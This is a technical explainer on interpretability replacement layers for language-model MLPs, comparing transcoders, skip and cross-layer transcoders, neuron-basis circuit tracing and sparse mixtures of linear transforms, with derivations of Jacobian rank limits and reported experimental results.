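# Replacement layers for language-model MLPs that go beyond one encoder nonlinearity

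## How a transcoder replaces an MLP layer, and what one nonlinearity leaves out

A replacement layer is a neural network trained to imitate a language model's MLP layer in a form that people can inspect. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. The usual replacement is the transcoder, which has many units, few of them active on any given piece of text. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the layer's input and, if the sum exceeds a threshold, adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by that sum. Several groups have since proposed units that compute more, for instance by applying a whole matrix or multiplying two quantities together. Others argue that one threshold is enough, or that the model's own neurons are adequate units.

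### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. In Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small open model from Google, that vector has 2,560 entries. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block changes the vector twice by adding something to it:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

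The attention layer brings in information from other positions (which the notation here omits), and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream, so at any depth this vector is the sum of the token's starting embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can therefore split the input of any late layer into contributions from earlier ones.

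In the original transformer the MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each intermediate number is a neuron, and the zeroing step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use a gated version instead:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

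The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. Neuron $i$ computes two dot products with the input, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and outputs $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) brought the design into transformers. It tested several gated layers on a task of filling in missing text, holding parameters and computation equal. The two best variants reached a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.633 and 1.636, against 1.677 for plain ReLU. A variant with no $\sigma$, just the product of two linear functions, reached 1.648. The product alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain, at least in these single full-length runs. Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helps.

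A ReLU neuron can add its output vector only with a positive coefficient, whereas a gated neuron can add it with either sign because $u_i$ can be negative while the gate is open. When the gate is large, $\sigma(g_i)\approx g_i$, so the neuron's activation is roughly the bilinear product $g_i u_i$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that strong activations of such neurons are positive about as often as negative, with the gate positive in both cases.

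### Features, sparsity and the transcoder

Explaining an MLP layer one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works because few concepts are present at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, in which two rarely active quantities are stored in a single dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each quantity unexplained. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer because it cuts off the interference, which is a large part of the reason for having a threshold.

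A feature, as the word is used for these methods, is a sparse unit with one direction that it reads and one that it writes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features by reconstructing a vector of activations from itself. A transcoder has the same shape but a different target: it receives the MLP layer's input and has to produce the MLP layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

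$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction $e_i$ that feature $i$ reads. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that it writes, and $z_i$ is its activation. They train it to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1 .$$

The first term measures how poorly the transcoder imitates the layer. The second penalizes total activation, which drives most activations to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active per token. Many later transcoders control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and zeroes the rest, while JumpReLU zeroes activations below a learned threshold and leaves the rest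 unchanged. Under either rule, each feature still has one encoder direction and one on/off decision.

Transcoder features tend to be interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The weights alone can also show what a feature responds to. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, they computed how strongly each vocabulary item would activate it. The top items were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

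Transcoders are much wider than the layers they replace. Each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and the public Gemma Scope transcoders for it have about 262,000 features per layer. Two thirds of the way through the model, one of these transcoders averages 47 active features per token and a denser one averages 154.

Two metrics measure how well a transcoder imitates an MLP layer. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the squared error divided by the variance of the true output, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The replacement KL comes from running the whole model with replacement layers in place of its MLPs and using KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities move. The two metrics can disagree. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's strongest neurons, added a small trained correction, and beat transcoders on KL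 but did clearly worse on FVU. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

### Replacement models, error terms and attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder produces a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) did this with a cross-layer variant, whose features can write to the outputs of their own MLP layer and all later ones. The largest version, for an 18-layer model, gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Reconstruction errors can also compound from one layer to the next.

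To study one prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each true MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add this difference, called the error term, back in as a constant. They also hold constant the recorded attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, and the recorded denominators of the normalisation steps that rescale the stream before each layer. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

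The exact match does not show that a transcoder is good, though, because an untrained one would pass the same check, with an error term that carried nearly the whole output. A better transcoder carries a larger share of each MLP output through named features. Ameisen and colleagues also state that matching outputs does not guarantee matching mechanisms. They compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and drifts away elsewhere, so they test their conclusions by intervention. In the procedure that *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes for a transcoder that writes to a single layer, the experimenter changes a feature's activation, computes how the transcoder's output would change, and adds that change to the MLP's output during a run.

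This freezing makes the path from one feature to a later one linear, up to the later feature's threshold. An active feature adds its write direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The signal then passes through additions, attention with fixed weights and division by fixed numbers, which are all linear operations. The later feature takes a dot product with its read direction before applying its threshold. The first feature's contribution to that pre-threshold sum is therefore its activation times a number that does not depend on how strongly any other feature fired, and the contributions of different features add up. When two features sit at the same position with only the residual stream between them, that number is the same for every prompt, as Dunefsky and colleagues showed.

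*Circuit Tracing* can treat influence as linear because each prompt determines which units are on, and a unit's output is a straight-line function of its input while it is on. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the construction to a diffusion model, states that interactions are linear "under the assumption of a fixed active set". The linear account stops being exact when a feature changes enough to switch another one on or off.

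The original MLP layer gives no such account, because the effect of one direction on another passes through thousands of neurons, each with a slope that changes with the input. An SAE does not help, since it describes the vectors before and after the layer but does not replace the layer itself.

Ameisen and colleagues collect these influences in an attribution graph, drawn for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Each edge's weight is the amount one node contributes to a later one, and the weights of the edges into a feature sum to its pre-threshold value. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so when much of an answer traces back to one, that part can't be traced any further. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

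### What sparsity makes expensive

A ReLU transcoder can approximate the product inside a gated MLP. It is a network with one hidden layer, and the universal approximation theorem guarantees that such a network, given enough units, can approximate any continuous function, including a product, as closely as one likes on a bounded range of inputs. But the theorem does not limit how many units the network needs or how many are active at once, and a transcoder is only useful if few are.

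A feature with one encoder nonlinearity cannot detect in a single step that two operands sum to 5. It would have to fire for 1+4 and 2+3 but not for 1+3 or 2+4. Its pre-threshold value is a linear function of the operands plus a constant, so the values for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as the values for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two both clear the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and they connect it with the lookup-table features they found when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One of these features covers the case where one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9.

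A gated neuron avoids this constraint. If its input contains the sum $s$ as a plain magnitude, the gate computes $s-4$ and the other projection computes $6-s$, then for whole-number $s$ the output is positive only at 5, zero at 4 and 6, and negative everywhere else. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues make a similar objection, that transcoders "shatter" a computation into very granular pieces. They consider the lookup table accurate in a sense but say it misses structure in the model, which may represent numbers geometrically so that a few simple transformations do the arithmetic.

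The other form of the cost has an exact statement. With $K$ features active, the transcoder's output is $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus a combination of $K$ write directions, so it lies in a $K$-dimensional subspace shifted by a bias. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input at one data point, is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top}.$$

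Each term has rank one, so the sum has rank at most $K$. For the gated MLP the corresponding matrix is

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{diag}(\sigma'(g)\odot u)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}(\sigma(g))\,W_{\text{up}}\big].$$

Since $\sigma$ is smooth, almost every neuron contributes something at every input, and the architecture doesn't limit the rank of the MLP's Jacobian to less than the full width of the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, the MLP's output can therefore respond to small changes in the input along up to 2,560 dimensions, compared with about 47 for the sparser transcoder. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made the same observation about ReLU models, whose input space divides into regions that each have a fairly high-rank linear map.

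The effect of this rank limit depends on how the Jacobian spreads its weight over directions. If a few dozen dominate, rank 47 is enough. To measure the limit, Shabalin and Piotrowski take the MLP's Jacobian at a token, find its best approximation of rank L0, and compute the cosine similarity between the two, which equals $\sqrt{\sum_{i\le L_0}s_i^2/\sum_i s_i^2}$ for singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ No transcoder with that many active features can do better. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, an equal number of the MLP's own neurons comes close to this maximum, while transcoders score 0.1 to 0.2 lower than those neurons. At layer 22 of the 4B model, the transcoder's similarity is only about 0.3. Training a transcoder on output error therefore seems to leave its Jacobian less accurate than the rank limit allows.

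### A worked case: a matrix that a context switches on

An MLP layer might apply a matrix $A$ of rank 512 to its input when some context is present (the text is in Spanish, say) and output nothing otherwise. That rank is realistic for the proposals under discussion, since Lindsey and colleagues train units that carry matrices of rank 32 to 512. The matrix $A$ is a sum of 512 pieces $s_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}$, each of which reads a direction $v_j$ and writes a direction $u_j$ with strength $s_j$.

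A ReLU unit that reads $v_j$ passes the coefficient $v_j\cdot x$ only when it is positive. To pass the negative values too, the transcoder uses a second unit that reads $-v_j$ and writes $-u_j$, because $c = \text{ReLU}(c)-\text{ReLU}(-c)$ for any number $c$. That makes 1,024 units, and about 512 are active on almost any input because exactly one of each pair is on. The same pairing appears on a small scale in the public Gemma transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, where an MLP neuron with any matching features typically has two, one per sign.

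The units must also stay off outside the context. If a direction $c$ in the stream has value 1 in the context and 0 elsewhere, each unit can take $v_j + Mc$ as input with a bias of $-M$, for some large $M$. In the context the two shifts cancel, and outside it the sum is far below zero. This is fragile because a single threshold both detects the context and measures the input. If $c$ is 1.1 instead of 1 in the context, all 1,024 sums shift by $0.1M$, which corrupts every coefficient.

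A transcoder can use fewer units by adding a constant to each coefficient to keep it positive, then subtracting the total added with one extra unit. This takes 513 units, but all of them are active, and their large activations increase the sparsity penalty. Any construction that reproduces the map needs at least 512 active units, because the Jacobian inside the context is $A$ itself, which has rank 512.

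Suppose the transcoder is now capped at 64 active units, the 512 directions matter equally, and the coefficients are independent and normally distributed. The 64 largest coefficients at each token then account for about half of the squared length of the output, so the FVU is about 0.5. The transcoder's Jacobian captures only 64/512, or one eighth, of the squared norm of $A$, for a cosine similarity of 0.35. A wider transcoder with the same cap, with units tuned to common combinations of directions, could reduce the output error further, but its Jacobian's rank could not exceed 64. It may therefore match the layer's outputs increasingly well and still respond wrongly to small changes in the input.

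A single unit that carries a matrix can handle this case. Its one gate opens in the context, and it outputs the gate's value times $Ax$. L0 falls from 512 to 1, but the number of parameters falls much less. At Gemma 3 4B's width, storing $A$ in factored form takes about 2.6 million numbers, against 5.2 million for the 1,024 paired units, and the version with 513 units takes about as many as the matrix. The L0 values also aren't comparable, because anyone who wants to know what the single unit does still has to read a rank-512 matrix, while the 512 units are simple.

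### Three tests for a richer unit

A proposal to go beyond the transcoder should first specify which nonlinearity it recovers, because the examples above involve different ones. A context that switches on a matrix calls for a gate separate from the linear map, while "sum is 5" calls for a product of two functions of the input. A layer built for the first may not help with the second.

FVU and replacement KL at equal sparsity are the natural measures of the error term, but equal L0 no longer means equal complexity once a unit can hold a matrix. A smaller error term is an improvement only if a person can follow what the replacement layer now captures.

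Finally, a replacement layer should keep attribution linear and computationally manageable. With one threshold per unit, fixing the set of active units is enough to make every influence a plain sum. A unit that outputs a gate times a matrix product depends on the input through both factors. Freezing the gate restores linearity but leaves unexplained why the gate opened, much as freezing attention patterns already leaves those patterns unexplained. Transcoder graphs are already large. Ameisen and colleagues report up to millions of edges even for short prompts, and their standard pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

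## The case for keeping one nonlinearity: skip connections and the model's own neurons

A transcoder needs hundreds of active features to represent a matrix that switches on in one context, which seems to be a reason to use richer units. Some researchers keep features with one threshold but add capacity, either through a dense linear path or by letting features write to several layers. Others use the MLP's own neurons instead of learned features.

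### A dense linear path beside the features

The skip transcoder, which Paulo and colleagues proposed, adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output:

$$\text{SkipTC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

They initialize $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ to zero, so the layer begins training as a constant function. The skip connection adds nothing to L0, because it has no units that switch on and off. In Gemma 3 4B it would add 6.6 million parameters, about half a percent of the 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

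Their motive is the rank limit on a transcoder's Jacobian. Without the skip path, features have to carry even the part of the MLP's linear response that is the same for every input. With the skip path the Jacobian becomes

$$J(x) = W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top},$$

which can have full rank even when a single feature is active. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same at every token. Between two tokens with $K$ active features each, this Jacobian can change by a matrix of rank at most $2K$, and the MLP's own Jacobian has no such restriction.

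Suppose the context that switches on the rank-512 matrix $A$ holds for a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the rest of the input has mean zero and the same distribution inside and outside that context. The best linear map is then $pA$, which on its own leaves an FVU of $1-p$. The skip path therefore explains 95% of the variance if the context covers 95% of tokens, and 2% if the context is Spanish text in a corpus that is 2% Spanish.

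Features can correct the remaining error, but the skip path at best halves the peak number of active features. With a matrix $W$ in the skip path, the features must supply $A-W$ inside the context and $-W$ outside. These two matrices differ by $A$, so their ranks add up to at least 512, and an exact match needs at least 256 active features in one of the two cases.

Products of two inputs are harder still. If the inputs are $m_1+\delta_1$ and $m_2+\delta_2$, where the $m$'s are averages and the $\delta$'s are independent deviations, their product contains the linear terms $m_1\delta_2$ and $m_2\delta_1$, which a skip path can absorb, and the term $\delta_1\delta_2$, which no linear map can even partly predict. A skip path also doesn't help detect that two numbers sum to 5, because a linear function satisfies the same parallelogram constraint as a feature's pre-threshold value.

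Later work quickly adopted skip transcoders. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) trains one with 32 active features on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and reports that the skip connection improves the approximation without lowering the features' automated interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) builds on skip transcoders because plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and the skip path fixes this. But automated interpretability scores measure how well a language model can describe individual features, so they would not fall if $W_{\text{skip}}$ were incomprehensible. Paulo and colleagues and *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* both leave analysis of that matrix to future work. The skip path is better than an error term because it works on new inputs and could in principle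 be studied, but for now it moves part of the MLP's computation into a dense matrix that nobody has explained.

### Features that write to later layers

The cross-layer transcoder adds capacity on the output side. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature of layer $\ell'$ has a separate write direction for every layer $\ell$ that it writes to:

$$a^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}x^{\ell'}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

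The reconstruction of layer 20's output can thus use active features from any of the first 20 layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a trained transcoder uses features from earlier layers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with a total of 360 active features per token, and training determined how these were spread across layers. Most layers from 10 to 22, where reconstruction is hardest, received 12 to 14 features each. Layer 36 received 0.9 on average, because features from earlier layers reconstruct part of what the last layers write. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but still received 13.8, which they link to the fact that an early feature can serve every later layer with little overhead.

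None of this makes a feature more expressive, since each one still takes one dot product and applies one threshold. The sum for a late layer has more terms, but the terms from earlier layers don't depend on anything added to the stream after their features read it. If the attention layer in block 36 adds new information, only features that read at layer 36 can use it, and on average fewer than one of them is active. With the earlier streams held fixed, the Jacobian of that layer's reconstruction therefore has rank below one on average.

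Cross-layer writing can remove a nonlinearity that the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a capital-city analogy (Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?). With one transcoder per layer, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses them into features at layer 1, and the average path from input to output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The graph is easier to read, and a missing feature in one layer no longer breaks the trace. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over successive layers, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the replacement is unfaithful to it. In a preliminary check on two small models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature relied on its cross-layer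 write directions, the less it resembled any neuron in the model.

### Tracing circuits through the original neurons

The other approach is to use the model's own neurons, which may make it unnecessary to train a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues had tried neurons as a baseline, setting every neuron below a fixed activation threshold to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison tests the threshold as much as the neurons. They argue that the same gradient-based tracing should instead be run with all the neurons in place of the transcoder features.

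Their own test uses subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", and they measure how strongly it prefers "have" to "has". They score every neuron (the model has 458,752 at each token position) by its effect on this preference, keep the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it.

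Two choices account for the result. Arora and colleagues take each neuron's activation before the MLP multiplies it by $W_{\text{down}}$, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinearity acting on each neuron separately, which makes individual activations meaningful in a way that output coordinates are not. They also changed the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over a series of intermediate activations. RelP instead takes one gradient through a version of the model with its nonlinearities frozen, and halves the gradient at each gated product to avoid counting the activation twice. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features with integrated gradients, but RelP closed the gap.

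The procedure has no error term, because it keeps every neuron in the model and reconstructs nothing. But "sparse" in a transcoder means that few features are active at each token, whereas here thousands of neurons may be active and few of them matter to a particular question. An MLP can be dense and still have a 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, with the other neurons doing other work. The learned features in this comparison also came from SAEs, so it does not directly show that neurons match transcoders.

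A harder example supports the same case. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the chat version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Tracing selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them by hand. These fell into the same groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic researchers had found in another model with cross-layer transcoders. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" neurons made it name other states' capitals. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

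### Neurons as a dictionary

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) treats the MLP layer itself as the dictionary. Each neuron's activation serves as a feature's activation, and its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ serves as the feature's write direction. Ye and colleagues scored the neurons on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse dictionaries, using either all the neurons or only the ten most active at each token.

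In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the scores are close. In one test, a language model describes a feature and then predicts where it will fire. The transcoder scored 0.79, the SAE 0.78, the top ten neurons 0.77 and all neurons 0.71. In another, which uses a few features to classify text, the transcoder scored 0.85 and the full set of neurons 0.83. But a randomly initialised baseline scored 0.68 on the first test and 0.80 on the second, above the 0.77 of the top ten neurons. Because untrained weights do this well, similar scores are weak evidence that two sets of units are equally good.

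A blind inspection by one author gave more mixed results. Of 50 units from each source, 27 transcoder features had a recognisable pattern, against 18 units from the top-ten version. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. For broader concepts, the count was 11 transcoder features and 9 neurons, too close to show a real difference at this sample size. Ye and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the transcoder's features wrote in directions that weren't close to any neuron's. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the MLP does not have, and they say their analysis can't distinguish the two.

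Mixture-of-experts models make the model's own neurons more attractive. Arora and colleagues point out that these models enforce sparsity by sending each token to only a few of many small MLPs. One layer of Gemma 4 26B, for example, has 128 small MLPs with 704 neurons each, of which each token uses eight, plus a shared MLP with 2,112 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against any transcoder with fewer than four features per neuron, which would mean at least 369,000 or so features for this layer. They conclude that in practice transcoders are not worth using on such models.

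### One gated neuron as two features

As defined, Ye and colleagues' rule keeps the neurons with the largest activations and so drops strongly negative ones. Gated neurons are strongly negative about as often as strongly positive, so this discards much of what the layer does. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each sign as a separate feature and derive what each one responds to in the input.

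Let $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ be the two directions that a neuron reads to compute $g$ and $u$. When the gate is large, the activation $a$ is roughly the product $g\,u$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

If $g$ and $|u|$ are of similar size, this points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. These are the neuron's two effective encoders. The positive feature writes $+w_{\text{down}}$ and the negative one $-w_{\text{down}}$. An identity shows where the pair comes from:

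$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

The product is large and positive when the input lies mostly along the first encoder, and large and negative when it lies mostly along the second. When $g$ is negative, $\sigma$ shuts the neuron off.

The approximation still works when $|u|$ and $g$ are somewhat unequal. If $|u|$ is three times $g$, and the two rows are orthogonal and of equal length, the gradient still has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the effective encoder. For 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. The dot product of the two encoders is $\|w_{\text{up}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{gate}}\|^2$, so they are nearly orthogonal when the rows have similar lengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead attribute this to $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$ being nearly orthogonal, but the angle between the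 rows doesn't affect the dot product.

Keeping only the $k$ neurons with the largest $|a|$ at each token makes the layer sparse, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128. A fixed threshold would work badly across layers, because in Qwen 3 the cutoff implied by a given $k$ grows about tenfold from early layers to late ones. Using the model's own neurons as features gives Gemma 3 4B 20,480 possible features per layer, compared with 262,000 in the public transcoder.

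The effective encoders describe the neurons and let researchers compare them with transcoder features, but the pruned layer doesn't use them and still computes $\sigma(g)\,u$ from both projections. This product lets a neuron, for example, respond to a sum of 5 but not to 4 or 6, which one thresholded dot product can't do. An argument against richer units that is based on these neurons therefore already relies on units richer than a transcoder's.

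### Correcting what pruning removes

Keeping only a few dozen neurons damages the output badly. In Gemma 3 4B the FVU exceeds 1, probably because the model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore train corrections and add them one at a time. In the table, $y$ is the output of the pruned layer and $S(x)$ is the set of neurons it keeps. The parameter counts follow from the model's width.

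| Version | Output | Trained numbers per layer in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $y$ | 0 |
| Tuned linear map | $W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$ | 6.6 million |
| Plus skip path | $W_{\text{recon}}\,y + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$ | 13 million |
| Plus rank-1 terms | $W_{\text{recon}}\,y + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b + \sum_{i\in S(x)} p_i\,(q_i\cdot x)$ | about 118 million |

The tuned map starts as the identity. Since $y$ is a sum of write directions scaled by activations, multiplying it by $W_{\text{recon}}$ transforms every neuron's write direction by the same matrix. The map doesn't affect which neurons the layer keeps or how strongly they fire, and the output still lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace shifted by a bias. But it can make the surviving neurons compensate for discarded ones that tend to fire with them. This small correction lets pruned neurons beat transcoders on KL, though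 its training objective includes KL and the standard transcoder loss does not.

The skip path has the same form and limits as in a skip transcoder. It can supply the average linear effect of the discarded neurons, and in these experiments it lowers FVU without improving KL.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the rank-1 terms as a contribution from each neuron, gated on its activation, with independent vectors for positive and negative activations. The natural reading, written out in the last row of the table, is that each neuron that survives pruning switches on a small linear map that reads the input along $q_i$ and writes along $p_i$. The vector $q_i$ need not resemble either of the neuron's effective encoders, and the map passes on $q_i\cdot x$ whether it is positive or negative. The decision to switch on is thus separate from the quantity measured, as the switched-matrix case required.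 This version is therefore itself a mixture of linear transforms, with rank-1 matrices gated by the model's own neurons.

On this reading, the new vectors add about 105 million parameters per layer, more than the 79 million in the MLP itself. Yet FVU fell slightly or not at all compared with the skip version, and KL did not improve. This is some evidence against richer units. But with 64 active neurons, the rank-1 terms contribute at most rank 64 to the part of the Jacobian that changes between tokens, and training could not change when they switch on. The transforms that Lindsey and colleagues train have higher ranks and learned gates.

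## Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

In July 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a replacement layer called a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. The layer consists entirely of units, each with a learned gate and its own matrix, and only a few units are active at each token. The researchers published it as a preliminary update on a method still in development, with experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*.

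### The lookup table for addition

Their criticism of transcoders starts with the lookup-table features that Ameisen and colleagues found for addition, such as the one for operands ending in 6 and 9. Covering every pair of final digits takes 100 such features, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. If the model adds with a simple geometric transformation, as Lindsey and colleagues suspect, the table gives the right answers but doesn't show the single operation that produces them.

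They expect the same problem throughout the layer. By their estimate, a transcoder that captured all of a model's computation would need "an astronomical number of features" and many more parameters than the model itself. They also attribute two known faults of sparse dictionaries to this granularity. In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on examples that a more specific feature already covers, so a feature for words beginning with L might not fire on "lion".

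Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on addition in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, support the geometric account but weaken the complaint. Earlier work had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Those neurons write into a low-dimensional subspace and fall into groups by Fourier period, the interval at which their response repeats as the numbers grow. In three public transcoders for the model, the only features with strong effects on addition closely matched these neurons. Removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So a transcoder doesn't always break addition into a table of single sums, and whether it does may depend on the model or the training.

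### One gate and one matrix per unit

A MOLT computes

$$\text{MOLT}(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x.$$

The sum runs over transforms. The gate for transform $t$ takes the dot product of the input with the vector $e_t$, subtracts the threshold $b_t$, and applies $\phi$ to the difference. The gate's value is zero at most tokens. The matrix $V_t$ has $r_t$ rows and maps the input to $r_t$ numbers, which $U_t$ maps to an output vector. The product $M_t = U_t V_t$ has rank at most $r_t$.

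A gated MLP already has this form. Its neuron $i$ contributes $\sigma(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{down}}$, which is a gate times the rank-1 matrix $w_{\text{down}}w_{\text{up}}^{\top}$ applied to the input. A transform of rank 512 therefore works like 512 gated neurons that share one gate. Most of the original layer's gates are nonzero at any token, whereas training a MOLT pushes most of its gates to exactly zero.

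So a MOLT can use fewer transforms than the original layer has neurons only if the neurons' gates tend to open in groups, each tied to some context. If every gate opened independently, a MOLT would need a separate transform for each neuron. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) proposes a similar hypothesis, that the MLP layers of trained transformers are close to mixtures of experts with few experts active at a time. It supports this by showing that sparse mixtures trained to imitate dense layers from several pretrained models approximate them well. This is encouraging for MOLTs, though a close fit doesn't show that the neurons' own gates open together.

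### The penalty and the shape of the gate

Lindsey and colleagues train a MOLT to reproduce the MLP layer's output, as one trains a transcoder, and add a penalty that keeps most gates shut. With an L1 penalty, the objective is

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{MOLT}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_t \|U_tV_t\|_F\;\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by making a gate a thousand times smaller and its matrix a thousand times larger. Transcoder training prevents the same problem by multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's write direction.

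The Frobenius norm is also a fair measure of how much a transform contributes. If the coordinates of $x$ are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, the average squared length of $Mx$ is exactly $\|M\|_F^2$. For the rank-512 matrix that a context switches on, with all 512 directions at strength 1 and the gate at 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{512}\approx 23$. A transcoder that reproduces the same map with paired units of unit write length has 512 of them active, and for normally distributed coefficients their activations sum to about 409 on average. The penalty is therefore about 18 times smaller for the single transform. This ratio could be quite different for real residual streams, which vary much more along some directions than others.

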